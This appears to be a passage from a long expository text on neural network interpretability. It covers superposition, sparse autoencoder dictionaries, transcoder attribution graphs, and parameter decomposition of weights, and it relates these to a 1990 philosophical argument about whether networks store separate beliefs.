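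Where the activations come from also affects whether single units are worth examining. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the individual numbers in a residual stream have no special status. Someone could scramble every list with an invertible matrix and adjust the weights that read from the list to undo the scrambling. The model would produce exactly the same outputs, but each position in the list would hold a different mixture of the original numbers. Inside a block, each unit's sum goes separately through a function such as a rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero. Scrambling the numbers there would change what the model computes, which can make features more likely to line up with units during training.

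### Why single units usually fail

Even inside blocks, most units in language models respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An analyst who sees that this unit is active learns little about the input.

Superposition is the usual explanation for mixed units. If a layer stores more features than it has units, some units must take part in several features. But units can also become mixed for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-or-off unit and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the unit switches on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs. Its average loss, which measures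 how little probability it gives to the correct token, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit switches on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also cites work by Lecomte and others in which units became mixed even though the network had room for one feature per unit.

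Philosophers proposed alternatives to single units well before this. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) argued that the vehicles in some networks are clusters of points in the activation space of a hidden layer, a layer between the input and the output. One example is NETtalk, a 1980s network that converted written English into speech sounds. Its training specified only the individual sounds, but its hidden-layer activations formed separate groups for vowels and consonants. Because the weights are fixed, nearby points have similar effects on the next layer, so the network should process a new input that falls in a familiar cluster in the way that worked for the training examples there. For Shea, this is why assigning content to clusters helps to explain how networks classify new examples correctly. Williams and colleagues count his proposal among the philosophical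 work that anticipated today's debate about directions.

Clusters suit a network that sorts inputs into a few categories, but they become unwieldy when many properties vary independently. The four coloured shapes in the earlier example form four clusters, which two directions describe just as well. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties could form over a million clusters but need only 20 directions. Directions can also express degrees, such as how positive a review is. This is largely why interpretability researchers have mostly looked for directions.

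### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to show how superposition works. Red, green and blue get one direction each in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2)

The activation is the sum of the directions for the colours that are on, each multiplied by that colour's strength. The next layer reads a colour back by taking the dot product of the activation with that colour's direction and passing the result through a rectifier.

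| Colours on | Activation | Red, green and blue readouts | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, and green at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is on, the other two readouts are negative, so the rectifier sets them to zero and recovers red perfectly. When red and green are both on at full strength, each reduces the other's readout by half. If green is on at half strength and red at full strength, green's readout is zero. When all three are on at full strength, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when nothing is on.

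Some of these errors come from the simple readout. If at most two colours are ever on, each activation corresponds to only one combination of strengths, so a more elaborate calculation could recover them. If all three can be on, different combinations can produce the same activation, and no calculation can tell them apart from the activation alone. For example, red at one third gives the same activation as red at 1 with green and blue at two thirds. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are on at once.

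Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn this trade-off through training. They trained a small network to store five features of decreasing importance in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were on most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each was off 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

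Large layers have much more room. If a layer has d units and n directions of length one, with n greater than d, the largest overlap (the dot product of two directions, ignoring its sign) must be at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane this is 0.5, but for 10,000 directions in a layer of 1,000 units it is only about 0.03. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the directions are well spaced and each feature is either on or off, a rectified readout can identify every combination of up to roughly √d active features, and almost all combinations of up to roughly d/log n, where d is the number of units and n is the number of directions. For the 1,000-unit layer, these are about 32 and 109, though the theorems leave out constant factors that could change both numbers considerably.

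### Learning a dictionary of directions

In a trained model nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Given an activation x, it first computes a strength for each entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here, wᵢ is the list of weights used to detect entry i, bᵢ sets how strong the evidence must be before the entry becomes active, and ReLU is the rectifier. The SAE then rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions, dᵢ, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant list c:

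x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the strengths of the active entries, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without the lengths, training could shrink this penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction correspondingly long. The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and using fewer or weaker entries.

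A high λ shrinks entries and removes weak ones, as a made-up case with one entry shows. Suppose its direction has length one and the activation lies along it at strength a. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2, or 0 if that would be negative. With λ at 0.2, an activation of strength 1 gives an entry of 0.9, and any activation weaker than 0.1 gives 0. With λ at 1, the entry falls to 0.5 and the cutoff rises to 0.5. A low λ keeps faint features but lets the SAE spread each activation over many entries, which are then harder to interpret.

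Other SAE designs can limit the number of active entries without this penalty and without shrinking the entries that remain. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of SAE, including two of these designs. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

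However, none of them guarantees that the entries match the parts the model uses. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for red and for square, and its data contain many red squares. Rebuilding a red square's activation from two entries, each at strength 1, gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" entry pointing halfway between the two can rebuild it just as accurately with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Because red squares are common, training therefore favours adding a combined entry to the SAE, even if every later layer processes colour and shape separately.

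### What the first large dictionaries found

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the 512-unit block of a one-layer transformer, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations. To measure what the SAE's reconstruction lost, they substituted it for the block's activity and compared the model's predictions with those it made when the activity was set to zero. A dictionary of 4,096 entries preserved 79% of the block's contribution to reducing the model's loss, and one with 131,072 preserved 94.5%.

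They also tested whether descriptions of the features matched what the features do to the model's output. A language model read each description and guessed which next tokens the feature made more likely, choosing from a mix of real and random ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for single units, where chance would give 50%. This is useful evidence because training had used only the activations, not their effects on the output.

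The researchers also tested whether the features only reflected patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary. Many of the new features each responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The richer features in the original dictionary therefore seem to depend on what the model learned.

Templeton and colleagues then trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. One entry, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, responded most strongly to the bridge itself and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

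Larger dictionaries had many unused entries. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 65% in the largest. The largest still had roughly 12 million active entries, but the method found far fewer features than the dictionary's size suggests.

### How much the reconstruction leaves out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. The 79% for the one-layer model is based on predictive loss, so the two figures can't be compared directly. How much variance a direction accounts for might not match how much it affects the output. For example, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance might determine whether the model answers yes or no.

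Scores based on loss also have limits. Bricken and colleagues expect each further improvement to require more features than the last, because many features are rare and matter only occasionally. The last 5% could therefore contain many features. A safety researcher looking for an unusual behaviour might care more about those than about the common features that produce most of the score.

More recently, Gerasimov and colleagues tested which entries account for the reconstruction. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different random starting point. They then masked either entries that reappeared in almost every run or four times as many entries that appeared in almost none. Masking the recurring entries damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The entries that rarely recurred responded mostly to surface patterns, such as punctuation and fragments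 of words. A dictionary can therefore contain many entries that have plausible descriptions but contribute little.

### Feature splitting

The features in a dictionary also depend on how many entries the researcher allows. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of encoding computer files as text, in their dictionary of 512 entries. With 4,096 entries there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more, a pattern they call feature splitting.

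The three base64 features in the larger dictionary separated cases that the model treats differently. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and a third to strings that would decode into ordinary text. The digit feature also predicted that the next token would not be a digit. This makes sense because the model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, would have merged neighbouring digits into one token.

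Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise that set. If so, choosing the right number of entries may not matter much. Williams and colleagues question whether one true set must exist. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct, and interpretability researchers might likewise choose a level of detail to suit their purpose.

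This works well if larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones into finer features. But Bricken and colleagues found that features could also merge as the dictionary grew, so the levels didn't nest neatly. An analyst may be free to choose the scale, but two dictionaries with different boundaries between features at the same scale are competing accounts of the model.

### Tracing an answer through the features

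An SAE shows what a layer's activation contains, but not how the model computed it. To study the computation, researchers can use a transcoder, which has the same design as an SAE but learns to predict the output of a block of ordinary units from the block's input, using a few active features. They can then replace the block with the transcoder.

Transcoders make it much easier to see how features influence one another. In the original model, the effect of a direction on a later layer depends on everything else passing through the blocks in between. A transcoder feature adds its direction to the residual stream, and a later feature detects part of that direction with a dot product. The earlier feature's influence on the later one is therefore its strength multiplied by a weight.

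In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to build attribution graphs for individual prompts. Their transcoders read from one layer and could write to all later ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train transcoders to stand in for the model's blocks.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record where each token directed its attention and how the model rescaled the activations. Hold these fixed.
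3. Replace the blocks with transcoders. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the block's real output minus the transcoder's prediction.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, error term and input token contributes directly to each later feature and to the score of the chosen answer.
5. Remove the parts with little influence and draw the rest as a graph.

One of their examples was a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". In simplified form, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas. The Texas feature and another that favoured naming a capital then activated a feature that promoted "Austin". The following made-up numbers show the calculation for that last feature:

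| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| "Name a capital" feature | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Error terms from earlier layers | – | – | 0.6 |
| Constant | – | – | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The analyst can repeat the calculation for the Texas feature and work back to the word "Dallas". But the 0.6 from the error terms is unexplained. It comes from whatever the transcoders missed, which could include another route to the answer.

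The error terms also make the graph look more faithful than it may be. They guarantee that the replacement model produces the same output as the original on this prompt, however poor the transcoders are. But the two models may compute that output in different ways, and the graph describes only the replacement. The graph also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, because the procedure takes them as given. A graph is best treated as a detailed hypothesis about the original model, whose weights still need separate analysis.

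Working with one input at a time avoids a problem caused by superposition. In the colour example, a later unit that detects red with weights (1, 0) also receives −0.5 whenever green is on. A complete table of how features affect one another would list this as a real connection, although it may only be a side effect of representing three colours in two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and say that avoiding them was the main reason they studied attribution graphs. If green is off, the connection contributes nothing and doesn't appear in the graph. However, a graph for one prompt may not show what the model does on others.

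### Features that are circles and curves

All these methods describe activations using separate directions, which may not suit some properties. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note recent evidence that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside several language models.

In a made-up example, a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a unit circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 360/7 (about 51) degrees round. One direction is not enough to tell all the days apart, because the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday but 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The model needs a second direction at right angles to Monday's. With both directions, it can also move three days forward from any day by rotating the activation about 154 degrees. The natural part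 to interpret is then the plane containing the circle, and the day it represents depends on the activation's position around the circle.

An SAE could still represent this circle with one entry for each day, each with a threshold just high enough to exclude the neighbouring days. The reconstruction might be very accurate, but the dictionary would list seven features without showing that Sunday is next to Monday or that one rotation works for every day.

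The problem is worse when a property varies more finely. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing text with a fixed line width, tracks the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve. Dictionary features covered different stretches of the curve, much as place cells cover different parts of a room. A larger dictionary could divide such a curve into shorter stretches, which would look like feature splitting even though the model was tracking only one quantity.

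But finding a circle doesn't prove that the model uses a single circular feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examined features related to months and found that their arrangement matched how often they were active together. This suggests that they are separate features in superposition, placed close together because they tend to occur together. Text that mentions two months could help distinguish these possibilities. Separate features could both be active, and their directions would add up, whereas a single position on a circle could represent only one month. However, a model with a circular feature might still represent both months by keeping them in different tokens.

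Curves undermine the assumption that each feature has one direction, but activations may still have meaningful parts. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if it consists of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features, and linear if each feature also corresponds to a direction. A curve that tracks line length could meet the first condition without the second, if a position on it means the same thing whatever the text is about. The curve would then be the candidate vehicle, as the line attractor was in the recurrent networks, and the dictionary entries would only mark places along it.

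## Dividing a model's weights into parts

Activations exist only while a network is processing an input, but what it has learned stays in its weights. If brains work similarly, a person's lasting beliefs must be stored in something like weights. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that in some networks no part of the weights could be a belief.

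### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's example network had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Half of the inputs coded for an animal and half for a property, and together they expressed a proposition such as "Dogs have fur". They trained the network on 16 propositions until its output was above 0.9 for the true ones and below 0.1 for the false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They then trained a second network of the same design on the same 16 plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and nobody could identify the difference that stored the extra proposition.

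The argument has four steps:

1. Everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate. A person can lose one belief and keep the rest, and one belief can cause an action while another, which would have had the same effect, plays no part.
2. In the network, each weight helps to store many propositions, and many weights contribute to every answer.
3. There is therefore no fact about which stored proposition produced a particular answer.
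4. If human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the everyday sense.

To illustrate the first step, they imagine that Alice wants to send some email and to see her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. In everyday psychology, it can be true that she went there today for only one of these reasons.

They also considered whether beliefs might be patterns of activation, but rejected this because such patterns come and go while beliefs last. Finding separate parts in a model's weights might therefore answer their argument, but finding features in its activations does not.

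The third step doesn't follow from the second, because individual weights are not the only possible parts. Take a made-up layer with two inputs, two outputs and these weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 3 | −1 |

The layer turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 2), and the input (1, −1) into (2, 4). Both associations use all four weights, and setting the top-left weight to zero spoils both. But the table is also the sum of two others, written here row by row:

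(3, 1; 3, −1) = (2, 2; 1, 1) + (1, −1; 2, −2)

The first part turns (1, 1) into (4, 2) and (1, −1) into (0, 0). The second turns (1, −1) into (2, 4) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). Subtracting the second part from the weights erases its association and leaves the other unchanged. So it is a fact that the first part produced the answer (4, 2), even though every weight was involved.

### Four conditions on the parts

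Parameter decomposition is a search for parts like these in trained models. Each part in the example is a rank-one matrix, which means that it responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its output. If v is the input direction and u the output direction, the part computes the dot product of v with the activation and multiplies u by the result. The decomposition of a weight matrix W is then a sum of such components:

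W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

There can be more components than W has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

Any matrix can be divided in endless ways. The made-up weights are also the sum of their two columns, (3, 0; 3, 0) and (0, 1; 0, −1), but then both inputs need both parts. To narrow the choice, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four conditions:

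1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
3. The needed components are enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others a researcher removes, wholly or partly.
4. Each component is as simple as possible. The rank-one form helps with this, and so does a penalty on components that many inputs need, which encourages the method to split a component that does two unrelated jobs.

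The second condition depends on their stated assumption that "a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input". They allow that it might use them all, but some much more than others. Without this kind of modularity, they say, a network would have no separable working parts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought their own network lacked this modularity.

The assumption is partly testable, since a network that violated it would need most of its components on every input. But the method rewards using few components, so finding that few are used is evidence of modularity only if those components actually carry out the model's computation. This makes the third condition especially important.

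### Random and adversarial removal

To apply the third condition, the method trains a second network to estimate how much each component matters at each token. This estimate, g, runs from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A component with g at 1 always stays at full strength. One with g at 0 can have any strength from zero to full, and the model's output should stay the same.

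Removing all the unneeded components at once is not a sufficient test of a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why with a fake decomposition. It has one component for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, and a leftover component that makes everything sum to the original weights. Keeping only the right component for each text gives a perfect score, but the decomposition is just a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the model. Switching some of the other components back on reveals the problem, because they interfere with the output.

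Stochastic parameter decomposition, an earlier method, chose r at random. The new method also uses adversarial removal, in which an optimiser adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. The two can give very different results. Suppose 100 components are judged unneeded, and at full strength half of them raise a token's score by 0.1 each and half lower it by 0.1 each, so their effects cancel out. Random strengths typically shift the score by about 0.3, but keeping all the components that raise it and removing all those that lower it shifts the score by 5.

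Such a result may not count against a decomposition. When a model stores many mechanisms in superposition, the idle ones may each add a little interference that normally cancels out. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that requiring complete robustness would exclude decompositions they consider valid. In their evaluations, the optimiser therefore has to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit accidents in just one. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

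### Decomposing a small language model

They applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The method could use up to 38,912 components for the model's 24 main weight matrices, and used 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 of these per token, or about 2%.

The next table shows how well the components predict text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

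| What is switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed components only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows that the gap between the losses is substantial, even though they look close. The needed components alone predict text about as well as the model did after 12% of its training.

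Adversarial removal does more damage than random removal. The researchers measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimiser steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The decomposition meets the third condition fairly well for random removals but fails it for adversarial ones.

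The researchers compared parameter decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's blocks of ordinary units at once. For a given number of active parts, parameter decomposition increased the loss less. However, it had been trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to copy each block. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared, and the best transcoder raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

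However, some of those transcoders had been trained on the original model's activations, and the loss rose by about 3 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders instead. With parameter decomposition, the increase stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in both settings. This suggests that some transcoders score well by fitting the conditions of their training rather than by copying what each block does. The decomposition also used about the same number of components when given up to four times as many as usual, so it showed little sign of feature splitting.

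Its results were less consistent across runs. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each direction to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained components score about 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, it might only make sense to ask which component produced an answer within a particular run.

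### Attention functions that span several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for each available token, and takes the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In parameter decomposition, by contrast, a single component can include weights from all the heads in a layer.

In the model's second layer, one query component and one key component, both active on nearly every token, direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing this query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component made no noticeable difference. The same query component and a second key component, which is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks, together direct attention to the last such boundary, with different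 heads covering different distances.

So a head can take part in several functions, each of which can involve several heads. This resembles a distributed representation, but in the weights. Removing a whole head would disturb several functions and might not eliminate any of them.

By contrast, a third pair of components, which links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", sits mostly in one head. It sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

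### Tracing "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, the researchers searched for the smallest set of components that would still predict "her" under random and adversarial removal of the rest. The set they found contained 150 components.

The two strongest routes through the components are easy to understand. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. Removing the last component on this route from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The other route responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

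When the researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial removal, they found only six components, almost all from those two routes. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did, but adversarial removal, which can switch some of the excluded components back on, brought the probability below 0.0005. The six can produce the answer in isolation, but they don't account for how the model suppresses other answers. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since the probability it gives "her" falls to 0.443 under the same test.

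The equivalent search for "The prince lost his crown" also gave six components. Running the princess sentence with those six made the model predict "his". This fits a mechanism in which the model predicts "his" unless something signals a female subject.

No component here appears to store the proposition that princesses are female. One component on the femaleness route is active on women's names and text about women, but also on some scientific writing. The answer comes from many components, most of which are also used for other sentences.

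### Editing components by hand

If a component does what an analyst thinks it does, changing it should have predictable effects. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that activates after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face. They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would finish emoticons as surprised faces. Changing how the model treats every colon would not have worked, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

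The edit worked, but it also changed predictions elsewhere. The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to the weights. With only 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on the surrounding text but larger ones on text in general. With 947, it had smaller side effects on both. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case, since a few of the model's components were devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

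In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made more precise edits by decomposing only what a model uses for chosen inputs. Their model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The inputs were two phrases common in Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd".

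The method trains on these phrases and on general text together. A few rank-one components must reproduce the output on the phrases by themselves, while on general text a leftover matrix can supply the rest of the output. The made-up layer shows why general text is needed. If a researcher tested only the input (1, 1), the part (4, 0; 2, 0) would look as good as the correct one, because both produce (4, 2). But subtracting that part from the weights would change the layer's response to (1, −1) from (2, 4) to (−2, 2). In the language model, training on the phrases alone likewise gave components whose removal badly disrupted the model's output on other text.

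With general text included, many of the components mattered for only one of the two phrases. Removing these components erased the model's ability to complete "np" or "pd", while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When the researchers swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. The divergence was below 0.1 on most other tokens, even where the model had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

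The swap is the stronger evidence. Training had required the model to keep working when unneeded components were removed, but never rewarded anything like exchanging two output directions. The researchers also report that they tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select a success from many failures.

The parts still depend on the chosen inputs. When the researchers decomposed the smaller four-layer model for the same two phrases, they found 77 components, but those phrases activate 1,708 components in the full decomposition. One reason is that components that always work together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. The method may also miss backups, which anyone trying to delete a fact from a model would need to find. If two mechanisms can each produce an answer, the method can keep one and leave the other in the leftover matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey found no sign of this for the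 two phrases, but they found some preliminary evidence of it in a decomposition for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

### How much of the 1990 argument survives

These results undermine the inference that a memory has no separate parts because its weights store many things at once. At least some trained networks have parts that researchers can remove or rewire individually, even though no single weight belongs to just one part. There can also be a fact about which part the network used, since a component that completes "np" after "numpy" has little effect elsewhere.

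But a network can have separate parts without having one for each proposition. In the 1990 network, the input is an animal followed by a property, so a first-layer component's response to a proposition is its response to the animal plus its response to the property. If a component responds with 1 to "Dogs have fur" and with 0 to both "Dogs have fins" and "Fish have fur", its response to "Fish have fins" must be −1. So no first-layer component can respond to just one of these four propositions. The second layer receives only four numbers, so it is unlikely to have a separate part for each of the 16 propositions.

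A successful decomposition of that network would more likely yield components for kinds of animal or groups of properties, each of which helps with several propositions. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would then be right that no part stores "Dogs have fur", but the network would still have parts with their own roles. The princess example suggests the same conclusion.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, found the closest thing to a stored proposition. They applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 Small, using one sentence about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and another about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a single direction active on "Woods" made the model much less likely to complete the second sentence with "golf". For Bryant, the largest effect came from suppressing one direction for his first name and another for his last. Other facts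 were largely unaffected. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that components found from isolated sentences are poorly constrained on other inputs, but Christensen and Smith did check the suppression on a set of 100 facts.

However, with the direction for Woods suppressed, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. A person who had lost the belief that Woods plays golf would presumably struggle with both questions. The direction seems to store a link from a name to a sport rather than a belief that the model can use in different ways. The completions "np" and "pd" are even less like beliefs, because they are fixed responses to fixed strings.

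A better test of the 1990 argument would remove one component and then test the model on paraphrases of a fact, reversed questions about it and conclusions that depend on it. If the model failed on all of these but still answered questions about related facts correctly, the component would behave much like a separate belief. The test would also need far larger models, since those in these experiments are tiny by current standards and may have few beliefs.

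## Checking whether another decomposition fits equally well

More than one decomposition can fit a network perfectly. For example, an analyst could divide the made-up layer that stored two associations by association or by column. In brains, incomplete recordings can also make different circuits look alike, but multiple decompositions can fit even artificial networks, where researchers can see every unit and weight.

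A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the method determine it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the parts. Otherwise, a part that seems to have a representational role in one analysis may have no counterpart in the next. To check for this, researchers can repeat the analysis with a different starting point or number of parts, or run it on an untrained network.

### Many explanations of one small network

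In a small enough network, researchers can count the explanations that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They then tested every circuit (a subset of units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output) in isolation, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these 85 circuits, they found on average about 536 consistent ways to label the units as logic gates such as AND and OR.

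They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for units whose states matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing those states affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

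Redundancy may account for part of this. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two pairs of hidden units. The first pair computes "at least one input is on" minus "both are on". The second computes "only A is on" plus "only B is on". Each pair contributes 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, and the output switches on when the total exceeds 0.5. Either pair gives the right answer by itself, so both would count as perfect circuits with different algorithms, even though the full network uses both.

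Running a circuit by itself can't reveal this, because the test leaves out what the excluded parts normally do. Bushnaq and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by switching unneeded components back on. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation should account for whatever it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

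### Retraining with a new seed

For SAEs, the most direct check is to train the dictionary again from another seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize overall similarity. An entry counted as shared if the weights that detect it and the direction it adds both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

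By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

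Many entries without a counterpart were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. The entry paired with it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss informative features, and a sensible description doesn't guarantee that an entry will appear again in another run.

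Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual entries recur across their 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They took one SAE as a reference and counted, for each of its entries, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of those SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures suggest much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

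The masking experiment showed that recurring entries contribute more to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than entries that rarely recur. They are also active more often, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, which is why the researchers masked more of the rarely recurring entries. An analyst who wants to explain most of a model's ordinary behaviour can therefore rely largely on recurring entries.

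With more training, the share of rarely recurring entries fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The original kind of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the entries, had almost no such entries, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active entries. The researchers avoided this trade-off by building a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most often across several runs. After brief further training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary.

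### Different directions in the same space

Two runs can find the same space but different directions within it. Suppose one dictionary contains the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another run finds the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.577 with each axis, so under the 0.7 rule it counts as missing from the first dictionary, even though it lies in the space the axes span.

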